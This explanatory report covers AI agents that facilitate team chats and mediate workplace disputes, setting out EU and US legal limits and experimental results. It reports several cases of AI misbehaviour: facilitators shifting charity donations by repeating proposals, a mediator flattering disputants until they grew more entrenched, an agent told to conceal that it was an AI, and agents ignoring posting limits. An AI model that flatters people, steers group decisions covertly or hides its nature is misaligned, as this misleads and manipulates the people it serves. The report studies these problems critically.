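In the European Commission's view, the ban covers only emotions inferred from biometric data, meaning data about a person's body or physical behaviour, such as the face, voice, gait or typing rhythm. An agent may therefore classify Tom's words as angry, but it may not infer his anger from his typing rhythm.

The Commission's argument for limiting the ban to biometric data is weaker than its clear conclusion suggests. Article 5(1)(f) does not mention such data. The Commission takes the limit from the Act's separate definition of an "emotion recognition system" and applies it to the ban for consistency. Its example of permitted text analysis is a system that determines the tone of an article, which is very different from analysing colleagues' messages during a quarrel. The guidelines are also not binding, and the EU's Court of Justice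 has the final say on how to interpret the Act, as the European Commission's *Commission publishes the Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence (AI) practices* (2025) explains. An employer who relies on the text exclusion is probably within the law, but a court could disagree.

The Future of Privacy Forum also finds it unclear whether the ban covers a meeting transcriber that can infer emotions as a side function, or a system that detects mood rather than emotion. The ban's definition also seems to cover individuals but not groups. The Commission exempts crowd-control systems that gauge the general noise and mood of a place, but an agent would have to infer the mood of ten colleagues on a call from their individual faces and voices, which looks much more like the forbidden example. If so, EU workplaces and schools cannot use most of the video-based group emotion recognition that Hamada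 and Kanai listed in 2022. A buyer should ask the vendor to remove such functions, since a promise not to look at the results may not be enough.

### Manipulation

Article 5(1)(a) of the EU AI Act bans AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. The ban applies only if the technique materially distorts the behaviour of a person or group by impairing their ability to make an informed decision, and causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. Article 5(1)(b) bans systems that exploit people's vulnerabilities due to age, disability or social or economic situation.

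These are high thresholds. An agent might meet them if it falsely told Marta that Tom had accepted a settlement and she then signed away her job. An agent that always lists the manager's preferred option first would probably not meet them, although it could steer the team for months. An employer who wants to prevent such steering has to use the agent's terms of use and testing.

### High-risk uses and the new dates

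Apart from the systems it bans, the Act classes some as high-risk, which are legal but carry heavier duties. In employment, these include systems for deciding on promotion or dismissal, allocating tasks according to a person's behaviour or traits, and monitoring and evaluating workers. According to DLA Piper's *EU Commission publishes draft guidelines on high-risk AI*, a tool can qualify if it materially influences a decision, even if a human makes that decision.

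Whether an agent falls inside the class depends on its intended job. An agent that lists the team's open questions is probably outside, but one that scores how cooperative each member is and sends the scores to the manager is inside. The Act exempts some systems that perform only narrow or preparatory tasks, but Faegre Drinker (2026) warns employers that a system that profiles workers cannot use this exemption. An agent that records how each member treats each of the others would almost certainly be profiling them.

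In education, the high-risk uses include deciding admissions, evaluating what students have learned and watching for cheating in tests. A chatbot that helps pupils take turns falls outside these, unless it also grades their contributions.

Systems that help a court or an alternative dispute body interpret the facts and the law, or apply the law to a case, have their own high-risk class. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) count employment mediation services among these bodies. They exclude proceedings that end in a voluntary agreement or a non-binding recommendation, because these have no legal effect on the parties. Arbitration usually does have a legal effect. An agent could therefore help Tom and Marta reach a settlement without falling into this class, but still be high-risk under the employment rules because it reports on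 how they behave. A separate 2025 amendment gives the parties to consumer disputes the right to know that a dispute body uses automated means and to ask for human review of the outcome.

None of the high-risk duties apply to such agents yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 27, 2026, postponed them to December 2, 2027 for stand-alone systems, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025) gives August 2, 2028 as the date for AI built into regulated products and cites late technical standards as one reason for the delay. Once these duties apply, employers will have to tell workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system, and assign competent people to oversee it.

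The delay does not affect the bans on inferring emotions and on manipulation. The Act's transparency duties, which help people recognise when they are dealing with an AI, have applied since August 2, 2026, as Piñeiro (2026) reported in *La Comisión publica directrices sobre las obligaciones de transparencia para los proveedores*. It is therefore already a bad idea to have an agent post under a human name and photograph.

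### What data-protection law adds

The GDPR covers ordinary text, so it applies even where the emotion ban does not. Because consent is a weak legal basis at work, an employer will usually rely on "legitimate interests" instead. The employer must show that the processing is necessary for a real purpose and that the employees' interests do not outweigh that purpose.

In 2022, Hungary's data-protection authority ordered Budapest Bank to stop using AI to analyse emotions in the voices of customers and employees, the Future of Privacy Forum reports. The authority also insisted on a separate weighing of interests for employees because of their subordinate position. It did not need to classify the voice data as biometric, so a regulator could apply similar reasoning to a system that scores anger in chat messages.

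The GDPR also limits the reuse of personal data. An employer who collects messages to help a team discuss its work cannot simply search them later for grounds to dismiss someone. Health data have extra protection, and they easily come up in quarrels, for example when Tom writes that Marta missed the deadline because of her depression. If the risk to employees is likely to be high, the employer must assess it in writing before processing any data.

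Marta has a right to ask for the personal data her employer holds about her. This can conflict with mediation, because the data may include what Tom told the agent in private. The employer must protect Tom's rights when it responds, but it cannot promise him beforehand that Marta will never see any of what he said. The best protection is to delete the records of private sessions soon after they end.

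People who work through digital platforms, such as delivery riders, have stronger protection, at least in law. According to the European Commission's *Future of Work in Europe*, the Platform Work Directive created the EU's first duties of transparency about algorithms at work. The directive, which applies from December 2026, also forbids platforms to use automated monitoring or decision systems to process data on workers' emotional or psychological state or their private conversations, with no exception for text.

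### Confidentiality, privilege and liability

A promise of confidentiality binds the people who make it. Legal privilege is stronger because it lets someone keep a conversation out of court. Conversations in human mediation often have some of this protection, but a chat with an agent probably does not.

In the United States, the Uniform Mediation Act, a model law that about a dozen states have adopted, protects communications in a mediation and defines the mediator as "an individual", which in such a statute normally means a human being. The EU's Mediation Directive, which covers cross-border disputes, protects mediators from having to give evidence in civil cases and describes a mediator as a "third person". Neither text was written with chatbots in mind, and a court might extend the protection to software that assists a human mediator. Until one does, disputants should assume the other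 side's lawyer may read what they type to an agent. If a quarrel could end in court, they should talk to a human mediator under a signed agreement.

An agent cannot be sued, so responsibility for its errors falls on people and companies. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal made the airline pay for its chatbot's wrong advice about refunds, and rejected the argument that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The same defence would probably fail for an employer whose agent wrongly told a team that one of its members had admitted fault.

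The vendor may be liable as well. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive applies to software placed on the market after December 9, 2026, and the harm it covers includes medically recognised psychological injury. It does not cover a damaged reputation or a bad settlement. The contract with the vendor matters for those losses, and many vendors cap what they will pay.

### One agent in Germany and in Illinois

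An employer might want to add an agent to the chat of a ten-person design team. The agent would summarise decisions, invite quiet members to contribute and let people talk to it privately about a conflict.

If the team works in Germany and has a works council, the employer should go there first. The council has a say over technical equipment that monitors employees' behaviour or performance. Courts extend this to equipment that is merely capable of such monitoring, so a chat agent easily qualifies. The employer then has to document its legitimate interest, assess the risks and tell the ten team members what the agent reads and how long it stores the data. The employer should also switch off all inference from voice, face and typing rhythm, and preferably the scoring of emotion in text too.

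The invitations to quiet members are the hardest part to classify. To send them, the agent must count each person's messages, which is a form of monitoring behaviour. If it discards the counts each day and shows them to nobody, the employer can fairly argue that it isn't evaluating workers. If the manager gets a weekly table of the counts, the employer should prepare for the high-risk duties that start in December 2027.

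The employer has more freedom in Illinois, where it can generally read messages on its own systems if it has told staff that it does. The state's Biometric Information Privacy Act requires a written release before a company collects voiceprints or scans of face geometry, but it doesn't cover typed messages. Employees can be required to sign this release as a condition of employment, though consent obtained that way is suspect under European law.

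Since January 2026, Illinois employers have also had to give notice when they use AI in decisions such as promotion, discipline or dismissal, and they may not use it in ways that have a discriminatory effect. These rules could apply as soon as a manager consults the agent's summaries in a disciplinary case. Federal labour law protects most private-sector employees when they discuss pay and conditions with one another, so a company could face a charge of unlawful surveillance if the agent reports such talk to management. Illinois has adopted the Uniform Mediation Act, but the private chats would probably not be privileged, because no individual conducts them.

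If four of the ten work in Berlin and six in Chicago, the employer can hardly apply two sets of rules to one channel, because every thread contains messages from both groups. The simplest solution is to give all ten the German terms.

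## Facilitating a discussion

Suppose the employer has settled the terms and the agent is in the channel with Priya, Tom and Marta, who have half an hour to decide which of two chapters to cut from their next report. A facilitator can summarise, ask questions, invite people to speak, keep time and argue against a decision that is forming too quickly. A language model can easily write any of these messages, but choosing when to speak, to whom and how much is hard.

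| Move | When it may help | To whom | How much, and the risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summarise | Several points are open at once | Everyone | Two sentences; a late summary drags people back to something they had finished |
| Ask | Members state preferences without reasons | Whoever made the claim | One question; members may start answering the agent instead of each other |
| Invite | Someone who may know something has gone quiet | That person, in the channel or privately | Once; a second public invitation looks like a reprimand |
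| Keep time | Halfway through and shortly before the end | Everyone | A few words; frequent reminders cut off useful disagreement |
| Dissent | The group agrees fast and nobody has said why | Everyone | One objection; a stream of them wears people out |

Inviting a quiet member to speak is the most delicate part of facilitating. If the agent asks Priya in the channel what she thinks, Tom and Marta learn that software has detected her silence. A private message avoids this, but then Tom and Marta don't know what the agent is telling her.

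### Robots that could not follow the argument

Before language models, researchers tested robot behaviors that required little or no understanding of what people were saying. Tennent and colleagues tried one of the least intrusive in *Micbot* (2019). Thirty-six groups of three solved a problem near a robotic microphone that stayed still, moved in a way meant to engage people, or moved at random. Group members spread their backchannels (short responses such as "mm-hm" that show someone is listening) more evenly with the engaging movement than with the still microphone. Groups with more even backchannels also tended to solve the problem better. But the engaging movement did not lead to more even backchannels than random movement did, so people may simply have reacted to movement.

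A talking robot had a larger effect on how much people spoke. In *Vulnerable robots positively shape human conversational dynamics in a human–robot team* (2020), Traeger, Strohkorb Sebo and colleagues had 51 groups of three play 30 rounds of a railway-building game on tablets with a small humanoid robot. Depending on the group, the robot followed each round with a vulnerable remark (such as an admission, a personal story or a joke), a neutral remark about the task, or silence. People with the vulnerable robot talked for an average of 254 seconds each, compared with 124 with the neutral robot and 120 with the silent one. Most of the extra talk was between the humans.

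People with the vulnerable robot did not share the time more equally than people with the neutral robot, though. Traeger and colleagues scored each person's talking time from 0 (exactly a third of the group's total) to 1 (all of it). The average was 0.14 with either talking robot and 0.25 with the silent one, which means a typical person's share was about 9 percentage points away from a third when the robot talked and 17 points away when it didn't. Vulnerable remarks therefore made groups talk more, but any remarks seem to have been enough to even out the talk.

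In *Robot Gaze Can Mediate Participation Imbalance in Groups with Different Skill Levels*, Gillet, Cumbal and colleagues (2021) used only a robot's gaze to encourage participation. The 72 participants played a word-dependent game in which a native speaker had an obvious advantage over a language learner. The two players took part more evenly when the robot adapted its gaze to encourage the less active one than when its gaze did not adapt. How much people spoke overall still depended mostly on their personal traits. Gaze can encourage someone without requiring an answer, but an agent in a text channel has no equivalent.

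Spoken encouragement from an agent can reduce the support that people give each other, and counting speaking turns would not reveal this. *The Influence of Robot Verbal Support on Human Team Members* describes an experiment with two insiders, one outsider and a robot. The robot's support led the outsider to contribute more, but the insiders gave the outsider fewer backchannels (short signs of listening, such as "mm-hm"). If an agent always welcomes one person's ideas, the others may feel less need to do so themselves.

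In all four experiments, the robot attended to the interaction among several people, or at least was meant to influence it, but many other designs don't do this. Tanjim, Mayen and colleagues (2026), in *The Individual-Targeting Assumption*, reviewed 63 studies of proactive robots, which act without waiting for a command, in group settings. In 38 of them, the robot treated each person as a separate target. Such a robot may mistake a glance at a friend for a loss of interest, or address one person before the group has decided whether to talk to it.

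The criticism that robots treat people individually rather than as a group applies least to facilitation. In 28 of the 46 studies where the robot was already part of a conversation, it used some property of the group, such as how members shared the speaking time. But in 22 of the 24 studies where the robot approached a group from outside, it treated people individually. A chat agent can make a similar mistake if it answers a question that one member asked another.

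### From transcript to trigger to message

A language-model facilitator needs a transcript, a rule for when to speak and instructions for what to write. In an experiment on hiring decisions, Córdova, Chiang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making*, separated the decision to speak from the writing:

1. Every ten seconds, the software checks the chat for new messages.
2. If it finds one, a language model reads the conversation and scores three possible moves from 0 to 100 for how helpful they would be. The moves are a summary, a nudge to a quiet member and an argument against the favourite option.
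3. If the highest score exceeds 70, the model writes a message of that type, using the conversation so far.
4. Before posting, the software checks whether anyone has written in the meantime. If so, it withholds the message and starts again.

According to the prompt, the score for a summary should rise when members discuss several points in parallel, the score for a nudge when a member has been silent for a long time, and the score for dissent when the group agrees quickly without objections. The final check is there because, in live conversation, even a good message can be out of date by the time the model has written it.

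Córdova and colleagues chose the 70, which is not a probability, from the anchor values in their scoring guide. They tried it on pilot conversations to make sure the agent neither interrupted constantly nor ignored silent members. A team with different habits would need its own trial.

The facilitator in *Bringing Everyone to the Table* (Alsobay, Rothschild and colleagues, 2025) had simpler triggers. It posted every 90 seconds and whenever someone addressed it. In *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (Parisi, Thain and colleagues, 2026), the model instead filled in a form each time, with a yes-or-no field for whether to respond. Its instructions were to speak rarely, wait for three to five messages from participants and stay silent if unsure.

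Models do not reliably follow instructions about how often to post. In one transcript that Parisi and colleagues published, the facilitator posted after two participant messages, then after three, then two, then one. A designer who wants a minimum gap between posts should enforce it in ordinary code, which can count messages and block a reply that comes too soon.

### Getting facts into the discussion, and getting people to use them

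Much of the best evidence on group decisions comes from hidden-profile tasks. In these tasks, researchers give each member only some of the facts about several options, so that the group can identify the best option only by pooling what its members know. Groups often fail because they tend to discuss what everyone already knows.

Alsobay and colleagues at Microsoft Research gave such a task to 281 groups of five, who had ten minutes to choose one of three fictional cities for a sports event. Some groups had no help, some saw a single message urging them to share information, and others had a facilitator, either a sixth participant or GPT-4o. Neither type of facilitator knew any of the 30 facts about the cities.

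Groups with GPT-4o as facilitator mentioned 2.9 more facts on average than groups without a facilitator. In 61% of the GPT-4o groups, every member contributed at least one new fact, compared with 39% of the groups without a facilitator. Yet only 23% of the GPT-4o groups chose the best city, compared with 31% of groups without a facilitator and 30% of those with a human one. These last differences are small enough to be due to chance.

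Missing facts were only part of the problem. Alsobay and colleagues scored each city using the facts a group had mentioned, adding one point for each positive fact and subtracting one for each negative. By this score, 63% of the GPT-4o groups had mentioned enough facts to choose the best city. Each member's own facts had favoured the same inferior city, and many groups apparently stuck with it.

Córdova and colleagues got a better result with 138 groups of three, who had to pick the strongest of three candidates for a faculty post. Without facilitation, 15 of 46 groups (32.6%) chose correctly. The number was 26 of 46 (56.5%) both with a facilitator that wrote to the whole group and with facilitators that wrote to each member privately. The facilitators did not know the right answer here either.

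This agent may have helped where the earlier one didn't because it spoke when the conversation seemed to call for it and argued against early favourites. But the task was also easier in one important way, because the members' private information pointed to different candidates and so they did not all start out favouring the same wrong one. Neither experiment can separate these explanations.

A group counted as correct only if all three members voted for the right candidate, and the odds of a unanimous vote were more than four times as high with a facilitator. Some of the gain may therefore have come from persuading the last dissenter in groups where two people already had the right answer. Groups with private facilitators revealed hardly more of the hidden facts about the best candidate than unaided groups did (1.9 against 1.7, a difference that could be due to chance). Pushing a group towards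 unanimity would do harm when the majority is wrong.

Participants rated the public facilitator higher than the private ones on seven of eight questions, and some disliked knowing that each member was getting different messages. Public and private facilitators did equally well on accuracy, so a work team would do better with an agent that posts in the channel and sends private messages only when a public one would embarrass someone.

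### The charity experiment

Parisi and colleagues at Google DeepMind studied group decisions that have no correct answer and only require people to agree. Participants, recruited online, worked in groups of three to help divide $7,200 in real money among nine charities. The sample of 879 comes from two experiments and includes a few people who took part twice in different groups.

Each group held three rounds, with three of the charities in each. Members first divided a budget individually, discussed it in a five-minute text chat, then divided it individually again. Groups whose members agreed more had more weight in the final donations, so everyone had a reason to seek agreement.

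The first experiment, with 204 people, compared three small, fast models from 2025: Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude 4.5 Haiku and GPT-5 mini. Each had the same short prompt to help the group agree on an exact split. The second, with 675 people, used only Gemini and compared two facilitation strategies against having no facilitator. One facilitator summarised views and pointed out common ground. The other, called "principles-based", looked for six problems, such as uneven participation or a group stuck between two options, and had a remedy for each. Every group went through all three conditions of its experiment in random order.

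The researchers measured consensus with Krippendorff's alpha, a standard statistic for agreement. They converted it to a scale from 0 to 100 with the formula (300α + 100) / 4, so that perfect agreement (α = 1) scores 100 and chance agreement (α = 0) scores 25. The second experiment gave these averages per round:

| | No facilitator | Summarising | Principles-based |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consensus before the talk | 88.7 | 87.6 | 87.9 |
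| Consensus after the talk | 95.9 | 96.1 | 95.0 |
| Human turns | 15.0 | 14.0 | 14.0 |
| Words by the three humans | 134 | 128 | 132 |
| Words by the facilitator | 0 | 186 | 120 |
| Variance of human turns | 2.22 | 2.39 | 2.14 |
| "I felt heard" (out of 5) | 4.5 | 4.4 | 4.4 |

Consensus rose during the discussions, but not significantly more when an agent facilitated. People took about one fewer turn with the agent present, and the inequality in turns hardly changed. Participants still preferred the facilitated discussions, and many said the agent had made sure everyone was heard. Parisi and colleagues call this an "illusion of inclusion", because neither turn-taking nor the ratings given right after each round improved.

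The task may partly explain the illusion. A variance of 2.2 means that people typically differed from the average of five turns by about 1.5, so these strangers were already sharing the conversation fairly well. In the earlier example, where Tom took 8 turns and Priya 2, the variance was 6. This experiment doesn't rule out that an agent could do more for a group like that.

The preference for a facilitator also needs some caution, because two of the three rounds had one, and people choosing at random would name a facilitated round two times out of three. People who preferred having no facilitator often said their group already agreed. Those who cared more about the outcome were less likely to choose the round without a facilitator (a correlation of −0.32), which suggests that people want help more when the decision matters to them.

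In the first experiment, participants preferred Gemini and GPT to Claude, which wrote the least. On average, Gemini wrote 539 words in a five-minute discussion, while the three humans together wrote 116. A company that chooses its facilitator by user ratings alone may well pick the one that writes the most.

The lack of any gain in consensus is weak evidence about groups in real conflict. Without a facilitator, the median consensus score after discussion was already 100, the top of the scale, so at least half of those discussions had no room for improvement. Participants all had the same information about the charities and did not stand to lose money or status. The discussions were also short, at five minutes. The experiment had no human facilitator for comparison, so it cannot show whether a trained person would have done better.

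### How a summary can move money

The facilitators changed what some groups decided. The share allocated to one charity, the Global Fund for Women, was 5.5 percentage points lower with the principles-based facilitator than with no facilitator, and 3.8 points lower with the summarising one. The summarising facilitator had explicit instructions not to suggest allocations or introduce its own ideas.

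Parisi and colleagues think the agents caused such shifts by repeating participants' proposals. Suppose three people would give a charity 30%, 30% and 0%, an average of 20%. The agent restates the 0% as one of the options, which makes it look like a formal proposal instead of a passing remark. If one of the other two then drops to 15%, the average falls from 20% to 15%, even though the agent has added no opinion and reported everyone accurately.

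A published transcript from a group with the Gemini facilitator shows how quickly this can happen. The group was dividing money between two animal charities and one that houses orphans. One participant, Bear, suggested 40% for each animal charity and 20% for the orphans. Another, Alligator, had put everything on the animals, but treated it as a bit of a joke and offered to change. The facilitator wrote out both splits, including the 0% for orphans. Bear then said 50% for each animal charity would be fine too, and in its next message the facilitator asked whether the group would be comfortable with that split and nothing for the orphans. Bear agreed, less than two minutes after making the original suggestion.

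The group was leaning that way anyway, so the transcript illustrates the mechanism but does not prove it. Repetition also does not explain why the Global Fund for Women lost money when another charity might have gained, because it can raise or lower a charity's share depending on which proposals the agent repeats.

The statistical evidence for steering is suggestive. Parisi and colleagues chose their sample size before they planned the steering analysis, and nine charities and two strategies gave them 18 chances to find a difference. The result for this charity (p < 0.001) would survive a standard correction for 18 tests. However, three people who have just reached an agreement are not independent observations, so a test that counted them separately would overstate the evidence. A better experiment would compare an agent that repeats numbers with one that summarises only reasons.

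Until someone tests this, designers can take simple precautions. The agent can ask each member for a figure before it posts any, then list all the figures together and mark which are tentative. A human chair who repeats a wild suggestion may have the same effect, but one agent could do so in thousands of meetings, and somebody who controls it could make it do so on purpose.

### Why slower, written mediation may do better

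An earlier Google DeepMind project, the Habermas Machine, had a more encouraging result. Tessler and colleagues presented it in the journal *Science* in 2024. It is named after the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who wrote about reaching agreement through free discussion. The system works from written opinions rather than joining a conversation. Each member of a small group writes an opinion on a political question, and a language model drafts several statements that might express the group's common ground. A second model predicts how each member would rank the drafts, and the system selects one by a voting rule. The members then criticise that statement, and the system revises it.

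Participants in Britain preferred the AI system's statements to those written by human mediators in 56% of comparisons, and rated them clearer, more informative and less biased. The participants' views also moved closer together. The human mediators were ordinary participants, not professionals, so the result doesn't show that the system outperforms an experienced mediator.

The written procedure avoids several problems of live facilitation. Everyone gives an opinion before seeing anyone else's, so a quiet member's view is included in full and an early number cannot influence the rest of the group. The agent does not have to guess when to speak. Members also read and correct the text it produces, which gives them a chance to notice if it has overstated somebody's position. In a live chat, the conversation has usually moved on before they can do this.

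Part of the difference may come from the questions, since people who disagree about politics have more room to converge than strangers who already agree about charities. The studies also measured different things, and the charity experiment is a good reason not to treat a preference for a statement as proof of a better outcome. The drafts could also be slanted. Alsobay and colleagues distinguish tools that supply a group with text, such as the Habermas Machine, from agents that take part in its discussion. A statement that all three of Priya's team can accept might say that both chapters have their merits, without telling them which one to cut.

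A group can combine the two approaches. Before the meeting, each of the three could write a few sentences about which chapter to cut and why. The agent would draft a summary of where they agree and differ, each would correct their own part, and they would discuss only the remaining disagreements.

### Arguing against the group

Groups that agree too early sometimes appoint a devil's advocate, someone who argues against the favoured option to test it. Reviewing earlier research, Han and Martelaro note in *Enacting Constructive Conflicts with AI Agents to Enhance Reconsideration* (2026) that people argue poorly for things they don't believe and that colleagues may come to dislike them for it. If an agent takes the role, no team member has to risk being disliked. Chiang and colleagues built a language-model devil's advocate in 2024 for groups making risk predictions, and found that it could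 improve the groups' decisions under some conditions.

Han and Martelaro tested a harsher version on 45 design students, who each worked alone to redesign a city website for reporting potholes and graffiti. After a first draft, one group reflected on its work, another followed written instructions for considering the conflicts between the people affected, and a third received two rounds of four objections from an agent, each from the standpoint of someone with a stake in the website.

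Both the written instructions and the agent led students to reconsider and improve more of their proposals than reflection alone did. Students with the agent also came up with more new ideas and discarded more ideas than those with the instructions, but a page of good questions still provided a fair part of the benefit at almost no cost. The experiment can't show how people in a group would react to being challenged this way, since no student had colleagues watching when the agent criticized their idea.

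It is hard to know when dissent would help a group. Parisi and colleagues' principles-based facilitator diagnosed a problem 1,682 times, and 636 of those diagnoses were of agreement that came too soon or without reasons. It usually responded by checking whether everyone really agreed. But most of these groups had started out close to agreement, and they had been promised more influence for agreeing. From the transcript alone, a model can't easily tell whether people agreed quickly because they hadn't thought about it or because the choice was easy.

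If Priya's team wants dissent, the simplest arrangement is to ask the agent for it. Once the three have a favourite option, one of them types a command and the agent posts its best objection, labelled as a test of the decision. The label lets people judge the objection on its merits without wondering whose side the agent is on. An agent that disagrees while posing as a human colleague raises different problems.

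### When to stay quiet

Bad timing is one of the most common complaints about agents that speak without being asked. Participants in Alsobay and colleagues' experiment found the GPT-4o facilitator more distracting than the human one, by 0.38 points on a five-point scale, though they rated neither as very distracting. Some felt rushed or singled out. The 90-second schedule was probably one reason. Another was probably the length of the messages, which averaged 79 words from GPT-4o and nine from the human facilitators. In a chat window, a 79-word message can push people's most recent messages off the screen.

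Members of the same group may also want different things from a facilitator. In the charity experiment, 71 comments asked the summarising facilitator to interrupt less, while 39 asked it to give more active guidance, so no single setting would have satisfied both sets of commenters.

Spoken conversation is even harder to facilitate. In *Towards Supporting Mediators in Human–Agent Collaboration* (Mukhopadhyay and Luther, 2026), teams of four solved timed escape-room puzzles while microphones fed a live transcript to an agent. (The title uses "mediators" to mean processes such as trust and planning.) One agent acted as a facilitator and posted summaries. These helped teams organise themselves at the start, but later the teams often found them redundant or late and paid less attention to them. Another agent acted as a fellow player. Its hints were occasionally just what a team needed, but it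 also interrupted conversations, added to people's workload and led some to rely on it too much.

Mukhopadhyay and Luther recommend that an agent help when a team has stalled and hold back when members are coordinating well. This is sensible, but a stalled team can look the same as one that is concentrating. Four people staring silently at a puzzle may be stuck or about to solve it. In a text channel, someone who has stopped writing may be checking a client's contract.

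An agent that asks "Would a summary help?" avoids some of this uncertainty but still interrupts, though more briefly. For the meeting about the two chapters, it could post the question and the deadline at the start, offer one summary ten minutes before the end and otherwise speak only when someone calls on it. If Priya still hasn't said anything halfway through, the three can let the agent invite her to speak once.

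## Mediating a dispute between colleagues

Halfway through the meeting about the two chapters, Tom writes that cutting anything is pointless because Marta will change the outline again. Marta answers that she is tired of doing his reading for him. They are now arguing about each other, so another summary of the chapters won't help. They agree to let the agent mediate.

A mediator usually hears each side, decides whether to meet them separately, looks for the interests behind their positions, helps them find options, records what they agree and checks later whether the agreement worked. A language model can write something plausible at every step. Most experiments concern the messages and proposals it writes during the argument, and most participants were strangers to each other.

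### Hearing each side

The agent can ask Tom and Marta the same few questions: what happened, how it affected them and what they want to be different next time. It can then summarise each account and ask the person who gave it for corrections.

An agent can easily make the mistake of adopting the first account it hears. If Tom writes that Marta changed the outline without telling anyone, and the agent asks Marta why she told nobody, it has decided the disputed point against her. It should instead ask how she let the others know. An agent with access to the channel can also check whether she announced the change, but finding her message in a busy thread would not settle whether Tom should have seen it.

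Some disputants now arrive with an account that another AI helped to write. *AI-assisted employee complaints are on the rise* (Colletta, 2026) reports that nearly three-quarters of European business leaders have noticed an increase in AI-assisted complaints, grievances or legal claims, though this is their impression and not a count. If a chatbot drafted Tom's grievance, the mediator may receive three pages of accusations from someone who mainly wanted a warning before the outline changed. Asking him to describe Monday in his own words is an easy way to find out what he wanted.

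### Meeting them separately

A caucus is a private meeting between the mediator and one side. Tom may admit there that he had muted the channel, which he would never say in front of Marta. The mediator can also find out how he would react to a proposal before anyone makes it. But Marta doesn't know what he is saying about her, and a careless or dishonest mediator can tell the two of them different things.

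An agent can hold both private conversations at once, at any hour. *Automated Mediator for Human Negotiation* (Bergen and Kraus, 2026) is one of the few studies to compare such conversations with those of professional human mediators. Thirty-eight students prepared for a dispute with two fictional roommates about chores, quiet hours and guests. Twenty talked for eight to ten minutes with a system built on GPT-4o, and 18 talked with a professional. Trust in the mediator rose by about the same amount in both groups, from 2.80 to 3.47 on a five-point scale with the AI and from 3.09 to 3.73 with the human.

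The AI affirmed what the students said in 36.6% of its messages, about twice as often as the professionals did (18.9%). Students who had talked with the AI then rated the disputed issues as slightly more important than before, by 0.20 points on average, while those who had talked with a human rated them as less important, by 0.36 points. An agent that agrees with whatever Tom tells it in a private meeting may send him back to Marta more certain that he is right, although the meeting is supposed to make compromise easier.

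Bergen and Kraus then instructed the agent to challenge vague answers and to ask how the roommates might see things. They also tightened the criteria of a separate model that checked each message before the student saw it. With 22 new students, the rate of affirmation fell to 16.8%. This drop shows that a designer can reduce flattery, but not that the students became more flexible. No student went on to negotiate with anyone, so it is unknown whether either kind of preparation leads to better agreements. Employers should not copy the instruction that told the agent not to mention being an AI unless the student asked.

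Some of what Tom says in private has to reach Marta, or the meeting achieves little. In *Exploring AI-Supported Disciplinary Mediation in Student Project Teams' Text-Based Communication* (2026), 12 university students tried an agent called Spritz during a scripted disagreement. They felt it softened the disagreement and made conceding easier. The paper recommends giving people control over how their private reflections become public statements. Tom, for instance, might approve the sentence "Tom would like a warning before the outline changes".

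Separate meetings make most sense when two colleagues keep insulting each other or have reached a deadlock. If they merely disagree about a fact, such as when the client moved a deadline, separate meetings only add secrecy. If one of them is afraid of the other, a human should take over from the agent.

### When someone gets personal

Once the two are talking again, one of them may attack the other. In *Using Robots to Moderate Team Conflict*, Jung, Martelaro and Hinds (2015) tested what happens when a robot responds to an attack. The 114 participants worked on a problem in 57 teams. Each team included a confederate (someone secretly working for the researchers) who made either a task-directed or a personal attack. The robot then tried to repair the damage in some teams and did not intervene in the others.

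Jung and colleagues were surprised to find that the robot's response to a personal attack made the group more aware of the conflict, which groups otherwise tended to suppress. They think the response drew attention to the broken norm.

Drawing attention to a personal attack can help or harm the group. If Tom calls Marta lazy and everyone pretends not to notice, the agent can let Marta know with a calm remark that this was not acceptable, but the remark also makes it harder for Tom to let the matter drop. Members can decide beforehand whether the agent should comment on personal attacks in the channel or write privately to the person who made them.

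People may also engage less with an agent when conflict begins. The University of Southern California's Viterbi School of Engineering described a 2019 study of three-person teams at a military academy, supported by an on-screen virtual agent named Chris. The researchers designed the 27 scenarios to make the teams fail and quarrel. Participants nodded at Chris, smiled and thanked it during planning, but they engaged with it less after the failure, when conflict arose.

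Some of the decline may have been due to loss of interest, because the conflict came late in the exercise. Chris had also contributed to the planning before the mission failed, which made Chris less suitable as a neutral mediator. An agent in a team's channel can have the same problem if one of its summaries helped cause the dispute. Current language models follow an argument far better than the agents of 2019 did, but this does not make them neutral about their own mistakes.

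### Looking for interests

A position is what someone demands, and an interest is the reason for demanding it. Tom's position is that Marta may not change the outline without permission. His interest may be to avoid throwing away two days of writing. Marta's position is that she must be free to change it, perhaps because the client calls her and expects a quick answer. Although these positions contradict each other, both interests could be met if Marta freely changed any section that nobody has started and warned the writer before changing any other.

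An agent can ask questions that bring this out, but it can also guess. Bergen and Kraus's system included a module dedicated to estimating each student's preferences and attitudes. Its error was 36% smaller than that of the human mediators, who had to run a conversation at the same time. Even a good guess is best put as a question, because Tom may feel patronised if software tells him he really needs recognition.

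*Robots in the Middle* (Tan, Westermann and colleagues, 2024) tested GPT-4o on 50 invented disputes of four messages each. The model chose up to three interventions from a list of 13 in a Canadian government guide, such as narrowing the issues, suggesting a break or holding separate meetings, and then wrote a message to the disputants. Human writers did the same, and evaluators compared the results without knowing which came from the model.

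The evaluators rated the model's choice of intervention as equal to or better than the human choice in 62% of the disputes. Its choice was better in 22 disputes and worse in 19. The model did much better at writing messages. The evaluators preferred its messages to the human ones in 60% of the disputes and rated them at least equal in 84%.

In one of the disputes, a person wants an embarrassing picture removed from social media, and the person who posted it refuses and mocks them. The human writer told the poster to delete it because keeping it up was illegal. The model suggested posting an image that both would find funny instead, and the evaluator preferred the model's message. That message is more polite and avoids ruling on who is right, but it treats the objection as a preference to balance against the poster's fun. A mediator that always looks for a compromise will fail people who are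 entitled to refuse one.

The researchers wrote the human messages themselves, and they had no mediation training and were not native English speakers. In *Can AI Replace Human Mediators?*, the lawyer Ralph Losey regards the absence of professional mediators as a major limitation. Nobody replied to the messages, so the study measured how good they looked, not how they affected a dispute.

### The refund experiment

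Hale and Gratch tested an AI mediator in live disputes. 164 people recruited online each played a seller in a quarrel over a basketball jersey. The buyer, who had wanted it for a sick nephew, believed it was the wrong one and demanded a refund. The seller thought the buyer had misread the listing. Each had also posted a negative review of the other. They had to settle the refund, the two reviews and whether anyone would apologise. After eight messages, either side could propose a final deal or walk away, but if either walked away, nobody received a bonus.

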